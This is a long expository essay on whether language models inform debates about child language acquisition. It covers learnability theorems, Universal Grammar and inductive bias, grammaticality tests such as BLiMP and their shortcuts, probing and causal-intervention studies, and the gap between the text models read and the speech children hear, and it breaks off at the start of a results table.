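The two logarithms are the prediction penalties that language models minimise in training. If the program takes 1,000 bits, the learner's total penalty is at most 1,000 bits more than that of someone who knew the true process from the start, even if the text is endless. The learner's predictions must therefore approach that person's as the text grows. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* extends results of this kind from predicting utterances to judging grammaticality, producing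 sentences and connecting form with meaning, all "under fairly mild conditions" and given enough data.

Piantadosi relies on Chater and Vitányi when he says that a learner can find the right grammar in the space of all computations. Kodner and colleagues object that he leaves out two conditions.

The first is that a computable probability distribution must generate the data. That excludes presentations like the one in Gold's proof, where the speaker plans each utterance to defeat the learner. Kodner and colleagues point out that Gold also proved something similar. If the speaker's sequence comes from a particular kind of computable function, a learner can go through a list of all such functions and guess the first one that matches everything heard so far. Each wrong function ahead of the right one eventually fails to match, so the guesses stop changing. In both results, the learner can learn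 more languages because they can be presented in fewer ways.

For actual children this condition costs little. Anyone who thinks that the human mind works by computation will expect human speech to meet it.

The other, much more serious condition is that the ideal learner must make calculations that no computer can carry out. To weigh every process by its shortest program, it would have to know which programs eventually produce output and which run forever, and no general procedure can decide that. Kodner and colleagues argue that the shortcuts needed to avoid these calculations leave the theoretical result "inert". Chater and Vitányi themselves listed as an open question how fast a learner with limited data could get close enough to the truth.

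Gold's list-searching learner is computable but far too slow to be practical. If the right function takes 1,000 bits to write down, about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates may come before it on the list.

Piantadosi is right that the "proof" in his textbook failed, because a learner can in principle acquire an infinite, productive system. But that result assumes a learner with unlimited data and impossible powers of calculation, so it is not evidence that a three-year-old could do the same.

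### From a restricted learner to Universal Grammar

Kodner and colleagues draw on computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what learners can achieve with given resources. They describe a trade-off between the range of things a learner can learn, the kinds of data it must handle, and the time and memory it has. As far as they know, every algorithm that learns all computable languages needs infeasible amounts of time and data. They conclude that feasible learning "requires navigating a restricted hypothesis space", and they consider feasible learning without such restrictions as likely as a perpetual motion machine.

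In 1963, Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller made a related argument that nobody could seriously propose that a child learns the values of 10⁹ parameters in a childhood of 10⁸ seconds. Piantadosi replies that the same reasoning would rule out learning that must take place in the brain. A person has about 80 billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, and a genome of 3 billion base pairs cannot specify them one by one, so experience must set a great many of them within the same 10⁸ seconds. A learner also does not need to set its parameters one at a time. A single sentence in subject-verb-object order can shift millions of them at once, and many different settings produce the same behaviour. The number of parameters is thus a poor guide to how much data a learner needs. This reply does not address the trade-off that Kodner and colleagues describe, which concerns the range of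 languages a learner can acquire.

Suppose that learning is feasible for children only because something narrows the options. Kodner and colleagues cite Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin, who lean towards learning from experience but suggest designing algorithms for restricted subsets of the context-free grammars. Kodner and colleagues think this restriction is essentially an innate mechanism of the kind proposed by defenders of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

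The restriction on the grammars children can learn may be innate, but the theorems do not show that it is specific to language. Learning theory describes the restriction only as a smaller set of grammars, which could have many causes. For example, a limited memory that favours dependencies between nearby words would make some grammars practically impossible to learn, but it would also affect how a child learns a dance or a route through town. Limits on the input could also help make a language learnable, for instance if parents present it in only some of the possible ways.

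Kodner and colleagues can reply that they mean Universal Grammar in the broad sense, which includes any such restriction. Their conclusion then follows almost immediately, but it no longer conflicts with Piantadosi's suggestion to give language models some of the cognitive limitations of human learners. The two sides really disagree about whether some of the restrictions apply only to language. Evidence that some do has to come from elsewhere, such as patterns across languages that no general limitation would predict.

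### Networks are not blank slates

If learners need a bias, then so do language models. Kodner and colleagues object to Piantadosi's description of their architecture as "relatively unconstrained". They ask why engineers would constantly adjust a network's layers and other details if its design had no effect on what it learns. Adapting a phrase from Rawski and Heinz, they add that ignorance of a bias does not imply its absence. Piantadosi cites the linguist Marco Baroni for the view that networks are linguistic theories. Kodner and colleagues quote Baroni's fuller claim that they are "linguistic theories, not blank slates", with built-in structural preferences that make language easier to acquire and process.

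Experiments can show such preferences directly by training a network on data that fit two rules and then testing which one it learned. Suppose a network learns to answer *aabaa* with *b*. It may have learned to return the third letter, which is a linear rule, or the letter in the middle of the matching pairs, which is a hierarchical one. The string *aaabaaa* distinguishes the two rules, because its third letter is *a* and its middle letter is *b*.

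Kodner and colleagues report that Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni (2020) trained several architectures on small data sets that fit both a hierarchical and a linear function. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, apparently inferred the hierarchical function, as did LSTMs with attention. LSTMs are an older design that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory. Without attention, they inferred the linear function, as did convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring items through a sliding window.

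Piantadosi says that language models could have learned linear rules, but that "the data strongly leads them" to hierarchical ones. In Kharitonov and Chaabouni's experiment, the training data fit both kinds of rule, and the architecture determined which kind a model learned. A large body of text is less ambiguous than their training sets, so Piantadosi may still be right about models trained on the internet. Children hear much less language, so their own preferences would have more influence on the rules they learn.

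The training objective also affects which rule a network learns. Futrell and Mahowald cite experiments by Tom McCoy and colleagues (2018), in which recurrent networks (the family that includes LSTMs) were trained to turn statements into questions and learned a linear rule. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used the same training data with a different, more realistic objective, and their models learned the hierarchical rule. So the preference for hierarchy depends on both the network's design and what it is trained to predict. None of the architectures has a built-in rule of grammar.

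### Hard limits and soft preferences

A bias can be a hard limit or a soft preference. A hard limit removes a grammar from the hypothesis space, so no amount of evidence can lead the learner to it. A soft preference makes the grammar less likely at first, but enough evidence will overcome it. A child with a soft preference of 1,000 to 1 for the narrow grammar in the earlier example would switch after hearing enough sentences of the other ten types. A child with a hard limit would never switch and would have to treat every one of those sentences as a mistake.

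Gold's theorem encouraged linguists to think in terms of hard limits, because it is about which languages belong to the class. Futrell and Mahowald think that neural networks suggest a different approach. They and Piantadosi both cite the discovery by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues that large networks can memorise random data. Such a network can fit practically any pattern in its training set, including noise, so its hard limits rule out very little. These networks often generalise well, although the older view of statistical learning implies that they should generalise badly. Something must therefore make them favour some fits over others. Futrell and Mahowald stress that the good generalisation surprised even specialists in statistical learning.

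It also weakens a common objection to drawing conclusions from language models. Critics have compared neural networks to epicycles, the circles upon circles that let Ptolemy match any planet's path while keeping the Earth at the centre of the universe. As Futrell and Mahowald summarise the objection, if networks can approximate anything, their ability to approximate language is uninformative. But Piantadosi's answer to Chomsky's "Anything goes" applies here too, because a network's soft preferences affect what it learns from a given text, regardless of what it could represent.

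Rawski and Heinz replied in their 2026 commentary that the supposedly soft biases hide hard ones. A network has a fixed, computable hypothesis space, a preference for short descriptions that depends on its architecture, and theoretical guarantees that assume independent samples. The trade-offs of learning theory remain whichever of these a theorist relaxes. Rawski and Heinz also rejected the label "domain-general", which Futrell and Mahowald use for biases that help with many tasks. They argued that a bias helps only to the extent that it suits the task, so these biases are also domain-specific, but of a different kind.

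Futrell and Mahowald reply that Rawski and Heinz use the terms so broadly that they become trivial. No learner can entertain uncomputable hypotheses, so in that sense every learner has a hard limit. Every learner also has some architecture, so if depending on the architecture made a bias domain-specific, every bias would be domain-specific. They say that in cognitive science a learner is domain-general if its biases do not restrict it to learning language, and that language models fit that description.

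Futrell and Mahowald have the better case on the word "domain-general", since the dispute over Universal Grammar has always been about whether a special endowment for language exists. Rawski and Heinz are right that a preference must fit the structure of language to help anyone learn it, but Futrell and Mahowald do not claim otherwise. A bias can suit language well without being exclusive to it. For example, Futrell and Mahowald discuss information locality, a preference for patterns in which words that help predict each other are close together, and they call it useful for language and probably for many other tasks.

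McCoy and colleagues first trained a network on many artificial languages that followed a generative theory of syllable structure, so that it acquired a bias toward the patterns the theory allows. The network could then learn a new syllable pattern from 100 examples, where standard networks needed 20,000. It could also learn languages that the theory rules out, but it needed far more data to do so. Kodner and colleagues could cite the first result as evidence that a strong bias reduces the need for data. The second result suggests that such a bias need not be an absolute prohibition.

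Whether people's own biases are hard is an open question. Futrell and Mahowald mention an experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues (2003), in which participants learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian. These were adults, however, and *A promise of LLMs*, a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, reports that children often make an irregular language more regular as they learn it, which adults and language models often fail to do. It also reports that the preference for natural kinds of language seems weaker in models than in people.

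### What a successful model could show

If a network learned English grammar as well as a child does, that could not be evidence against the claim that learning requires some bias. The counting argument applies to every learner, so the network would have a bias that suited English.

Whether a model's success tests the claim that the bias must be strong depends on how much text the model learned from. Success with internet-scale text is compatible with the claim, since plentiful data can make up for weak preferences. Success with a child's amount of language would be more telling, but Kodner and colleagues write that if small-data models ever succeed, it will be because they encode "non-trivial structural priors". That may well be true, but if researchers infer the strength of the bias from the success itself, no result could contradict the claim. Researchers need to measure the bias separately,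 for example with ambiguous data like Kharitonov and Chaabouni's, and then see how strong it is in the networks that succeed.

The claim that a working model could weaken most is that learners *must* have an inborn bias specific to language. A single network without such a bias would refute it by learning grammar from roughly what a child hears. Alex Warstadt and colleagues wrote in 2019 that human-level performance by "linguistically uninformed" networks would be clear evidence limiting the phenomena to which the argument for such a bias applies (quoted in Kodner and colleagues). Bazin and colleagues say more cautiously that language models might prove that syntax is learnable without hard constraints on the hypothesis space. Either result would show only that such learning is possible, and children might still have a language-specific bias, because evolution can equip a species with more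 than the minimum.

A failure would be just as hard to interpret. A network that did worse than a child on the same number of words might lack an inborn grammar or some other advantage that children have, such as seeing what people are talking about. To find out whether children's bias is specific to language, researchers have to test whether the preferences that guide children in learning grammar also appear when they learn other sequences, such as melodies.

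## How grammatical knowledge is tested in a language model

Most tests of a language model's grammar use minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, one of them grammatical and the other not:

- The keys to the cabinet are on the table.
- The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

The researcher runs both through the model and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each. Training minimizes the negative of this total. The model passes if the grammatical sentence has the higher total, by any margin. Here the first five words are the same, so they contribute equally to both totals. Suppose the model then gives *are* a probability of 1/8 and *is* a probability of 1/32, and gives the remaining words the same probabilities in both sentences. The verb adds −3 bits to the grammatical sentence's total and −5 bits to the other, so the grammatical sentence's total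 is 2 bits higher. The model's score is the share of pairs it gets right, so guessing would score 50% on average.

The best-known collection is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs covering 12 areas of grammar. Bazin and colleagues explain that its human baseline comes from twenty paid evaluators, who each judged five pairs from every set. Individually, they agreed with the labels on roughly 90% of pairs, and their combined answers agreed on 96%. BLiMP's sentences were generated from templates, so some describe odd events. The sentences in SyntaxGym, the smaller collection that Piantadosi cites, were designed by hand to avoid this.

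Pairs of sentences are necessary because a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar. In an example from Hu and colleagues, GPT-2 assigned a lower probability to *The moons emerge* than to the ungrammatical *The moon emerge*. People seldom write about several moons.

Their analysis describes a speaker who chooses a message m with probability P(m) and then puts it into words, with a small probability ε of making a grammatical mistake. The correct sentence has a probability of about P(m). A version with one mistake has a probability of about A · ε · P(m), where A is a roughly constant factor that reflects, among other things, how many different mistakes are possible. Subtracting the logarithms gives

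log P(correct) − log P(faulty) ≈ −log ε − log A.

P(m) cancels out, so the difference within a pair reflects only the mistake. Suppose people mention one moon 1,000 times as often as several, and one attempt in 100 at saying *The moon emerges* comes out as *The moon emerge*. Then *The moon emerge* is ten times as probable as *The moons emerge*, but 100 times less probable than its grammatical counterpart, *The moon emerges*.

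Hu and colleagues also measured how poorly probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they aren't paired. They pooled the sentences from five English test sets and calculated how often a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one. For GPT-2 and Meta's Llama-3-70B, the figure never exceeded 75%, even after correcting for sentence length and word frequency. The same models got about 80% of the matched pairs right.

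Evelina Leivada and colleagues see this as a difference from people, who can judge a sentence without comparing it with another. The objection shows that a sentence's probability is not a judgment of grammaticality, but not that the model lacks grammatical knowledge, since a model that predicts text well should assign low probability to sentences about rare events, even grammatical ones.

### Asking for a judgment

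Another way to test a model is to ask it whether a sentence is grammatical, as linguists ask people. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues tested three language models this way and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards "yes". Hu, Lupyan and others replied in 2024 that language models do align with human judgments on key constructions.

The two methods can disagree because, to answer the question, a model must not only know grammar but also know what "grammatical" means and be able to answer questions truthfully. Hu and colleagues imagine a model trained on text in which the word "grammatical" never occurs. It would know just as much about sentence structure as a model trained on ordinary text, but it could not answer the question. Base models come close to this case. Lupyan reports that researchers can infer grammaticality from the probabilities these models assign,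 although the models seem unable to give explicit judgments.

Asking a model about grammar can also make it look more competent than it is. A chatbot trained on linguistics textbooks may judge a famous kind of sentence correctly by repeating what linguists have written about it. Futrell and Mahowald point out that a model might answer questions about grammar with an entirely different system from the one it uses to write ordinary text.

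### Shortcuts in the test sets

A good score on minimal pairs is evidence of grammatical knowledge only if a model could not get it by simpler means. Kodner and colleagues inspected BLiMP's items on subject-verb agreement. In two thirds of them the verb directly follows the subject, as in *Most legislatures haven't disliked children*, so they do not test agreement at a distance. The rest have another noun between the subject and the verb, as in *A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes*. But the subject is the leftmost noun in every item, so a model that followed the linear rule "agree with the leftmost noun" would get them all right. Sentences such as *The senator's nieces have left* would detect this, because the leftmost noun is singular and the subject is plural.

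The items on reflexive pronouns have similar flaws. They are meant to test Principle A of binding theory, which makes *herself* refer to the structurally closest eligible noun. It allows *I think she loves herself* and excludes *I think she loves myself*. GPT-2 scored 100% on one of BLiMP's seven sets for this principle. Every sentence in that set ends with the pronoun, and its first noun is either the first word or follows a word like *the* or *every*. A model can therefore get every item right by matching the last word to the first noun.

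In another of the seven sets, a model could solve nearly every pair by checking whether the word after the pronoun ends in *-ing*. The exceptions are 13 pairs in which the supposedly correct sentence is a copy of the incorrect one, such as *Leslie imagined herself skated around the hospital*. The Principle A items in Zorro, a collection designed for models trained on child-like data, are even weaker tests, because only the grammatical sentences contain the letters *ing*. A program that searched for those letters would score 100%.

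Neural networks do find such shortcuts. Kodner and colleagues cite networks that appeared to recognise skin cancer in photographs but were responding to the rulers and surgical ink in the pictures of tumours. In a test with four possible answers to each question about an image, models that received only the answers chose correctly 52.9% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance and 65.7% when the models also received the images and questions. Kodner and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a shortcut in a test does not prove that a model used it.

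They also object to how Piantadosi reads an older result. In 2019 Alex Warstadt and colleagues trained a classifier on top of an LSTM to sort sentences into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and its accuracy was around 75%. Accuracy can mislead when one label is more common. If 70 of 100 sentences are acceptable, a program that always answers "acceptable" is right 70% of the time, although the correlation between its answers and the labels is zero. The classifier's correlation was only about 0.3, compared with 0.65 to 0.8 for people. The best model in the study scored close to 1 on basic word order but only 0.15 on matching reflexive pronouns to their antecedents. Those figures are now out of date. Lupyan, citing the 2024 reply, says that GPT-4 is better than people at judging whether sentences follow the norms of grammar.

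### Katzir's sentences

Rarer constructions are harder to handle with shortcuts, and several involve gaps. In *I know who you talked with yesterday*, *who* is a filler that belongs to the empty position after *with*, called the gap. Fillers and gaps must occur together, so *I know who you talked with Mary yesterday* and *I know that you talked with yesterday* are both ungrammatical.

In 1967 the linguist John Ross observed that if one of two joined clauses contains a gap, the other must contain one too. Katzir tested ChatGPT on this in 2023 by asking it to choose the better of two sentences. Both began with *The person that Mary met __ yesterday* and ended with the verb *arrived*. They differed only in the clause between (the underscores mark the gaps and were not in his prompt):

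- *and that John will talk to Ed about __ tomorrow*
- *and that John will talk to Ed about his new idea tomorrow*

The second version breaks Ross's rule because the added clause has no place for *the person*. ChatGPT chose it, explaining that it was clearer and more informative.

This was a single exchange that relied on asking the model. In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) instead measured probabilities in seven models. The training data ranged from 8.6 million tokens of transcribed conversations with children to 402 billion tokens for GPT-j. All seven models handled the simple gaps correctly and assigned a low probability to a gap inside an island, where English does not normally allow one.

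The researchers then turned to two constructions in which one gap makes another acceptable:

- Across-the-board movement: *I know who John met __ recently and is going to annoy __ soon.*
- Parasitic gap: *I know who John's talking to __ is going to annoy __ soon.*

In the parasitic example, the gap after *talking to* is inside the subject, which is an island, and is allowed only because there is another gap after *annoy*. Putting *you* after *annoy* fills that second gap and makes either sentence ungrammatical. A model that has learned the pattern should therefore assign a higher probability to *soon* than to *you* there. All seven models assigned a higher probability to *you* in both sentences.

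To check whether the choice of words explained the poor results, Lan and colleagues generated 8,064 sets of sentences with parasitic gaps and 6,624 with across-the-board movement. GPT-3 did best by a large margin, preferring the grammatical continuation in 40.9% of the parasitic-gap sets and 71.6% of the others. Because the models might simply tend to predict an object after a verb like *annoy*, Lan and colleagues also compared the preference for *you* after a beginning with the filler *who* to the preference after one without it, *I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy*. If *who* weakened the preference for *you*, the model would have learned something about the dependency, even if it still preferred *you*. The models did not show an adequate grasp of the two constructions on this measure either.

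When Lan and colleagues added examples of both constructions to the training text of one model, its performance improved considerably. They tentatively infer that ordinary text contains too little evidence for these patterns, and that children who master them must bring something of their own. This inference depends on the quality of the test sentences. *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (2025) identifies unintended ambiguities, complicated noun phrases around the parasitic gaps, and more than one possible way to repair the ungrammatical versions. The example above is hard to read because *I know who John's talking to* sounds like a complete sentence, with *John's* meaning *John is*, so *is going to annoy* comes as a surprise. In the paper's preliminary experiments, the quality of the sentences significantly affected the probabilities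 that the models assigned to the words that decide the test.

Later models do much better on such constructions, at least in English. Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and Llama 3 to rate 80 sets of sentences in English and Norwegian from 1 to 5. GPT-4 gave the expected ratings on all the English parasitic-gap items and 83% of the English across-the-board items. In Norwegian, it did so on 29% of the across-the-board items, and its ratings were off by two points on average.

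Johnsen's test has its own weaknesses. He calls sentences such as *Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?* ungrammatical when he describes the materials but generally well formed when he discusses the results, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. GPT-4 also got every English question-formation item right. But the ungrammatical example he prints is *Had the boy who is crying will go outside?*, whereas the linear rule would produce *Is the boy who crying will go outside?* A model could reject Johnsen's sentence because *had* and *will* clash, without knowing which verb to front.

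### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can reduce the risk of shortcuts by examining how a network reaches its answer. One way is to train a probe on the vectors that the language model computes. To look for tree structure, the researcher starts with sentences whose structure is known. In *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the words *cabinet* and *are* are neighbours in the string but several steps apart in the tree, while *keys* and *are* are close in the tree. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning, in work of 2019 that Kodner and colleagues cite, looked for a matrix B such that

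‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of steps between words i and j in the tree,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the network's vectors for the two words. If the same B also works on new sentences, the vectors contain the information needed to rebuild the tree.

A probe that is too flexible can learn to parse sentences itself, because the vectors inevitably carry information about which words are in the sentence. It can then succeed even if the language model computes no tree. Researchers can check for this by giving the same probe a meaningless task, such as learning a random label for every word. If it learns the random labels as easily as the trees, its success with the trees is weak evidence that the language model computes them. Even when a simple probe passes this check, the result does not show that the language model uses the information.

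Causal interventions address this last problem. The researcher changes one part of the network's internal state and observes whether the output changes as predicted. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, used this method on seven constructions, among them questions, relative clauses, clefts (*It was the boy that the man liked*) and topicalisation (*The bagel, I liked*). Many linguistic theories hold that these share an underlying structure. The experiment had three steps:

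1. Run the model on *I know who the man liked*, where the sentence can end, and on *I know that the man liked*, which needs an object such as *him*.
2. Find a direction **a** in the space of the network's vectors that carries this difference. With **s** as the vector from the sentence with *who* and **b** as the one from the sentence with *that*, replace **b** by **b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**)**a**. This copies over the part of **s** that lies along **a** and leaves the rest of **b** alone. A good **a** makes the model expect the *that* sentence to end.
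3. Apply a direction learned in this way to a different construction, such as a cleft, and see whether it has the same effect there.

The experiments used the openly available Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and kept those parameters fixed. The search for **a** is itself a kind of training, so it could find structure that is not in the model. Two controls guarded against this. One was subject-verb agreement, which also links words at a distance but involves no gap. The other compared verbs like *ran* with verbs like *liked*, so the model had to choose between the same two continuations, a full stop or an object, for a reason unrelated to fillers.

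Directions learned from some constructions carried over to others left out of training. In single-clause sentences, the effect was significantly larger than in either control at every position measured. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the effect at the verb averaged 9.06 on the study's odds scale, and including the tested construction in training made no significant difference there. A shortcut tied to the wording of one construction would not transfer like this, so the result is better evidence of abstract grammar than any BLiMP score.

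The sharing has limits that a single general rule would not predict. The effect at the verb was significantly stronger when the fillers matched in animacy (*who* with *who*, not with *what*), although animacy plays no part in the usual accounts of these constructions. Directions learned from single-clause sentences did not transfer well to sentences with an embedded clause. Frequency seemed to matter too. Boguraev and colleagues counted 504 restrictive relative clauses but only six pseudoclefts (*What the man built was …*) in a sample of 16,622 English sentences from the web. They suggest that models develop robust mechanisms for common constructions and process rare ones by borrowing from similar common ones. They leave open whether the imperfect transfer is a flaw in the models or whether human grammar is just as fuzzy.

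Other experiments have found less sharing. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) calls the results of retraining studies mixed. In one, Katherine Howitt and colleagues (2024) found that giving LSTMs more examples of clefts or topicalisation did not improve their handling of other filler-gap constructions. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar failure in models trained on child-language data. Both sets of findings could be right, because these studies tested whether training on one construction helps a network learn another, whereas Boguraev and colleagues examined what trained transformers do.

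Such interventions require access to a model's internal states. Outsiders do not have this access to closed commercial models, so the best evidence about mechanisms comes from models much weaker than the ones people use every day.

### ChatGPT's failures and the models of 2026

For their 2025 paper *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Elliot Murphy and colleagues questioned the models directly. In one prompt they asked for a Minimalist syntax tree of *The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John*. In another they defined *glart* as both a group of alien creatures and the action of pleasing, and asked whether *Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts* was grammatical. In their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Murphy and colleagues conclude that the models capture statistical regularities but "do not infer grammar the way humans do".

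Lupyan calls it absurd to judge a model's grammatical knowledge by its failure to draw a parse tree. His five-year-old is a highly competent speaker but cannot draw a parse tree or say what makes a sentence ungrammatical. He thinks language use is what counts, and if a model that uses language proficiently does not conform to Minimalist syntax, "so much the worse for minimalist syntax". The doctor sentence, as Lupyan quotes it, is also a poor test because it has three subjects and only two verbs.

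Futrell and Mahowald say that even as professional linguists they were unsure how to answer the question about *glart*. The prompt does not specify whether the verb takes an object, or whether its subject is the one who pleases or the one who is pleased. They admit they picked one of the more fanciful prompts. In early 2026 they tried the question on the latest ChatGPT and Claude, and both gave excellent answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer Murphy and colleagues had intended and added that it might change if the verb assigned its roles differently from *please*. Futrell and Mahowald do not generally endorse testing models with single prompts, and they consider analysing sentences on request a different skill from knowing a grammar.

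The replies are right that a model's failure to explain grammar doesn't show that it lacks grammar, since the same reasoning would deny grammar to most children. But Lupyan's appeal to use doesn't establish what a model represents, because more than one mechanism could produce fluent use. The interventions on fillers and gaps give more direct evidence of what it represents.

Frontier models can now hold long, fluent and coherent conversations, and Futrell and Mahowald consider their mastery of language in normal use self-evident. But they also note that the structures inside language models can be wrong and do not always generalise the way people's seem to. Johnsen's Norwegian results suggest that English scores may overstate a model's grammatical knowledge, although they come from GPT-4, which is now an old model.

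Katzir had already written in 2023 that his conclusion would still hold if the next GPT learned Ross's rule from even more text, because his claim was about what people and models learn from a comparable amount of language.

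## How much more text models read than children hear

No commercial model comes close to meeting Katzir's condition that it learn from only as much language as a child does. Researchers call this difference in the amount of language the data gap. Kodner and colleagues estimate that children hear at most about ten million tokens a year, or 50 million by the age of five. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on 300 billion tokens, which is 6,000 times that five-year total. Piantadosi accepts a gap of this size, writing that the training sets exceed children's input "by a factor of at least a few thousand", and he calls it probably the most important limitation of current models as accounts of acquisition.

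The ratio depends on the model. Google's 2018 model BERT learned from 3.3 billion tokens, only 66 times the 50 million words a five-year-old has heard. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) puts the training data of many current models at one trillion to ten trillion words, or 20,000 to 200,000 times as much as the child has heard.

It also depends on the child. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank takes a million words a month as a rough upper bound on the speech around a child, and 100,000 a month as the figure for children who grow up with little language around them. For adults he adds reading. Two or three books a week since childhood could bring a twenty-year-old to 400 million words. Dividing the training sets by these figures gives:

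| Person | Words so far | GPT-3 (300 billion) | A 2026 model (10 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year-old, low estimate | 3.6 million | 83,000 times | 2.8 million times |
| Three-year-old, high estimate | 36 million | 8,300 times | 280,000 times |
| Five-year-old, low estimate | 6 million | 50,000 times | 1.7 million times |
| Five-year-old, high estimate | 60 million | 5,000 times | 170,000 times |
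| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 750 times | 25,000 times |

These sums overstate the gap a little because they count each token as a word, and tokens include punctuation and pieces of words. Frank's own 2023 estimate of the gap was four or five orders of magnitude (powers of ten) for children and at least three for even the most literate adults. The gap between a five-year-old and a model trained on ten trillion words is now five or six orders of magnitude.

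### Counting a child's words

Kodner and colleagues base their ceiling on two American studies, by Betty Hart and Todd Risley (1992) and by Jill Gilkerson and colleagues (2017). Hart and Risley visited 42 families once a month, recorded an hour of talk each time, and extrapolated from those hours. Brookes Publishing's summary of their book *Meaningful Differences in the Everyday Experience of Young American Children* gives the result as almost 45 million words over four years for a child of professional parents and 13 million for a child in a family on welfare. The higher figure is about 11 million words a year, so the ceiling of ten million is roughly the rate in the most talkative group.

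The extrapolation is fragile because an hour a month is a small sample and the visits tended to fall in the early evening, when families talk a lot. The groups were also small. Hart and Risley's article for the American Federation of Teachers, *The Early Catastrophe*, lists 13 professional families, 23 working-class families and six on welfare. According to Science News' *Huge ‘word gap’ holding back low-income children may not exist after all*, a later study found that caregivers in poor Black families in Alabama spoke 1,838 words an hour to their children, about three times the 616 that Hart and Risley reported for their welfare families and not far below the 2,153 for their professional ones.

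Gilkerson and colleagues replaced the visitor with a small recorder in the child's clothing. They collected 3,213 twelve-hour recordings from 329 English-speaking families in the Denver area, and software estimated the number of adult words near the child. The average was about 12,300 a day, or 4.5 million a year. At that rate a five-year-old has heard about 22 million words, and the ratio of GPT-3's training words to the child's rises from 6,000 to 13,000. The software doesn't separate overheard speech from speech addressed to the child, and it leaves out what other children say.

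Both omissions matter more outside North America. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, report an estimate that Tseltal Maya children under three in southern Mexico hear 3.63 minutes of speech an hour addressed to them and another 21 minutes addressed to others. Counting the overheard speech makes their input almost seven times as large. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* found that Shipibo-Konibo children in Peru hear 3.9 minutes of directed speech an hour, nearly half of it from other children.

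Children in such communities appear to reach basic language milestones at similar ages to children elsewhere, although the evidence is mostly descriptive. To find out whether overheard speech helps, Foushee and Srinivasan tested Tseltal infants, who spend much of their first year in a sling on their mother's back. Each infant saw two pictures while the caregiver named one of them. The researchers compared how long the infant looked at a picture when the caregiver named it and when she named the other one. The 21 infants in the analysis, about eleven months old on average, looked longer at the named picture for all eight pairs of common nouns. In a second experiment, the infants also showed knowledge of respectful greeting terms, which they can only have learned by overhearing because adults use them with each other and never with infants.

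The experiments tested words, not grammar. But if infants learn from overheard speech, counting only the speech addressed to them underestimates their input and overstates the gap between children and models.

### Frank's explanations for the gap

Frank suggests three reasons why children need so much less language, and he thinks more than one may be right.

Evolution may have given children prior knowledge, such as basic concepts of objects, agents and events, or constraints on learning that make such concepts emerge quickly. This is a broader idea than Universal Grammar. A child who already divides the world into objects and agents can more easily learn what nouns and verbs mean, even without any inborn grammar.

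*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) compares how vocabulary grows with input. In children the growth accelerates, so the same amount of additional speech yields more new words later than it did earlier. Language models showed no such acceleration, even when trained on child-directed speech. Frank proposes that children's increasingly efficient use of their input could help explain the data gap, though the evidence for this is indirect. A fixed stock of inborn concepts would not obviously produce this pattern. It looks more like the result of children getting better at learning, perhaps because each word they know makes the next one easier to work out.

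The senses may also help explain why children need fewer words than text models. A child hears *cup* while seeing, holding and drinking from one, whereas a text model has to infer what cups are from other words. *Language and Experience* (1985), by Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, describes how blind children acquired English, including words like *look*, which one girl understood as exploring with her hands when it applied to her. Sight is therefore not necessary for acquiring a grammar. But blind children still touch things, hear tones of voice and take part in activities around them, so their success does not show that a child could learn from words alone.

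Frank's remaining candidate explanation is social interaction. Adults talk with children about what they are doing together, and they often simplify their speech. The Tseltal findings are evidence against the strong version of this idea, that children need a great deal of speech addressed to them. A weaker version may still hold, since an infant on its mother's back witnesses nearly all her conversations at close range. Frank also points out that developers now train chatbots further on human feedback, and that this interaction probably made ChatGPT good at conversation. But those models had already processed hundreds of billions of words, so their improvement does not show that interaction reduces the amount of language a learner needs.

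Part of the gap may also come from unequal tests. Researchers tend to give models complex reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of help. Frank still expects a gap under equal conditions, because adults pass most of the models' tests after exposure to far less language. His standard for success is flexible reasoning about new tasks, such as learning the rules of a board game. Kodner and colleagues are concerned with learning grammar, which may not require the same amount of data.

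### Child-directed speech as training data

Researchers can test one part of the social explanation directly, by giving a network the words that adults say to children. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, did this with 29 million words from CHILDES, a public archive of transcribed conversations with children. They compared it with equal amounts of four other kinds of text:

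- TinyDialogues, conversations that GPT-4 wrote for them, with a child of two, five, ten or fifteen as the main participant;
- Wikipedia;
- film and television subtitles;
- a mixture from the BabyLM challenge, a competition for models trained on limited data, which includes transcribed speech, children's books and Wikipedia.

They trained two small networks from scratch on each, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and RoBERTa, a masked model, with 125 million. They tested grammar with Zorro's minimal pairs, on which guessing scores about 50%. For word meaning, they measured how closely the networks' word-similarity scores correlated with people's.

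| Training text | GPT-2, grammar | GPT-2, meaning | RoBERTa, grammar | RoBERTa, meaning |
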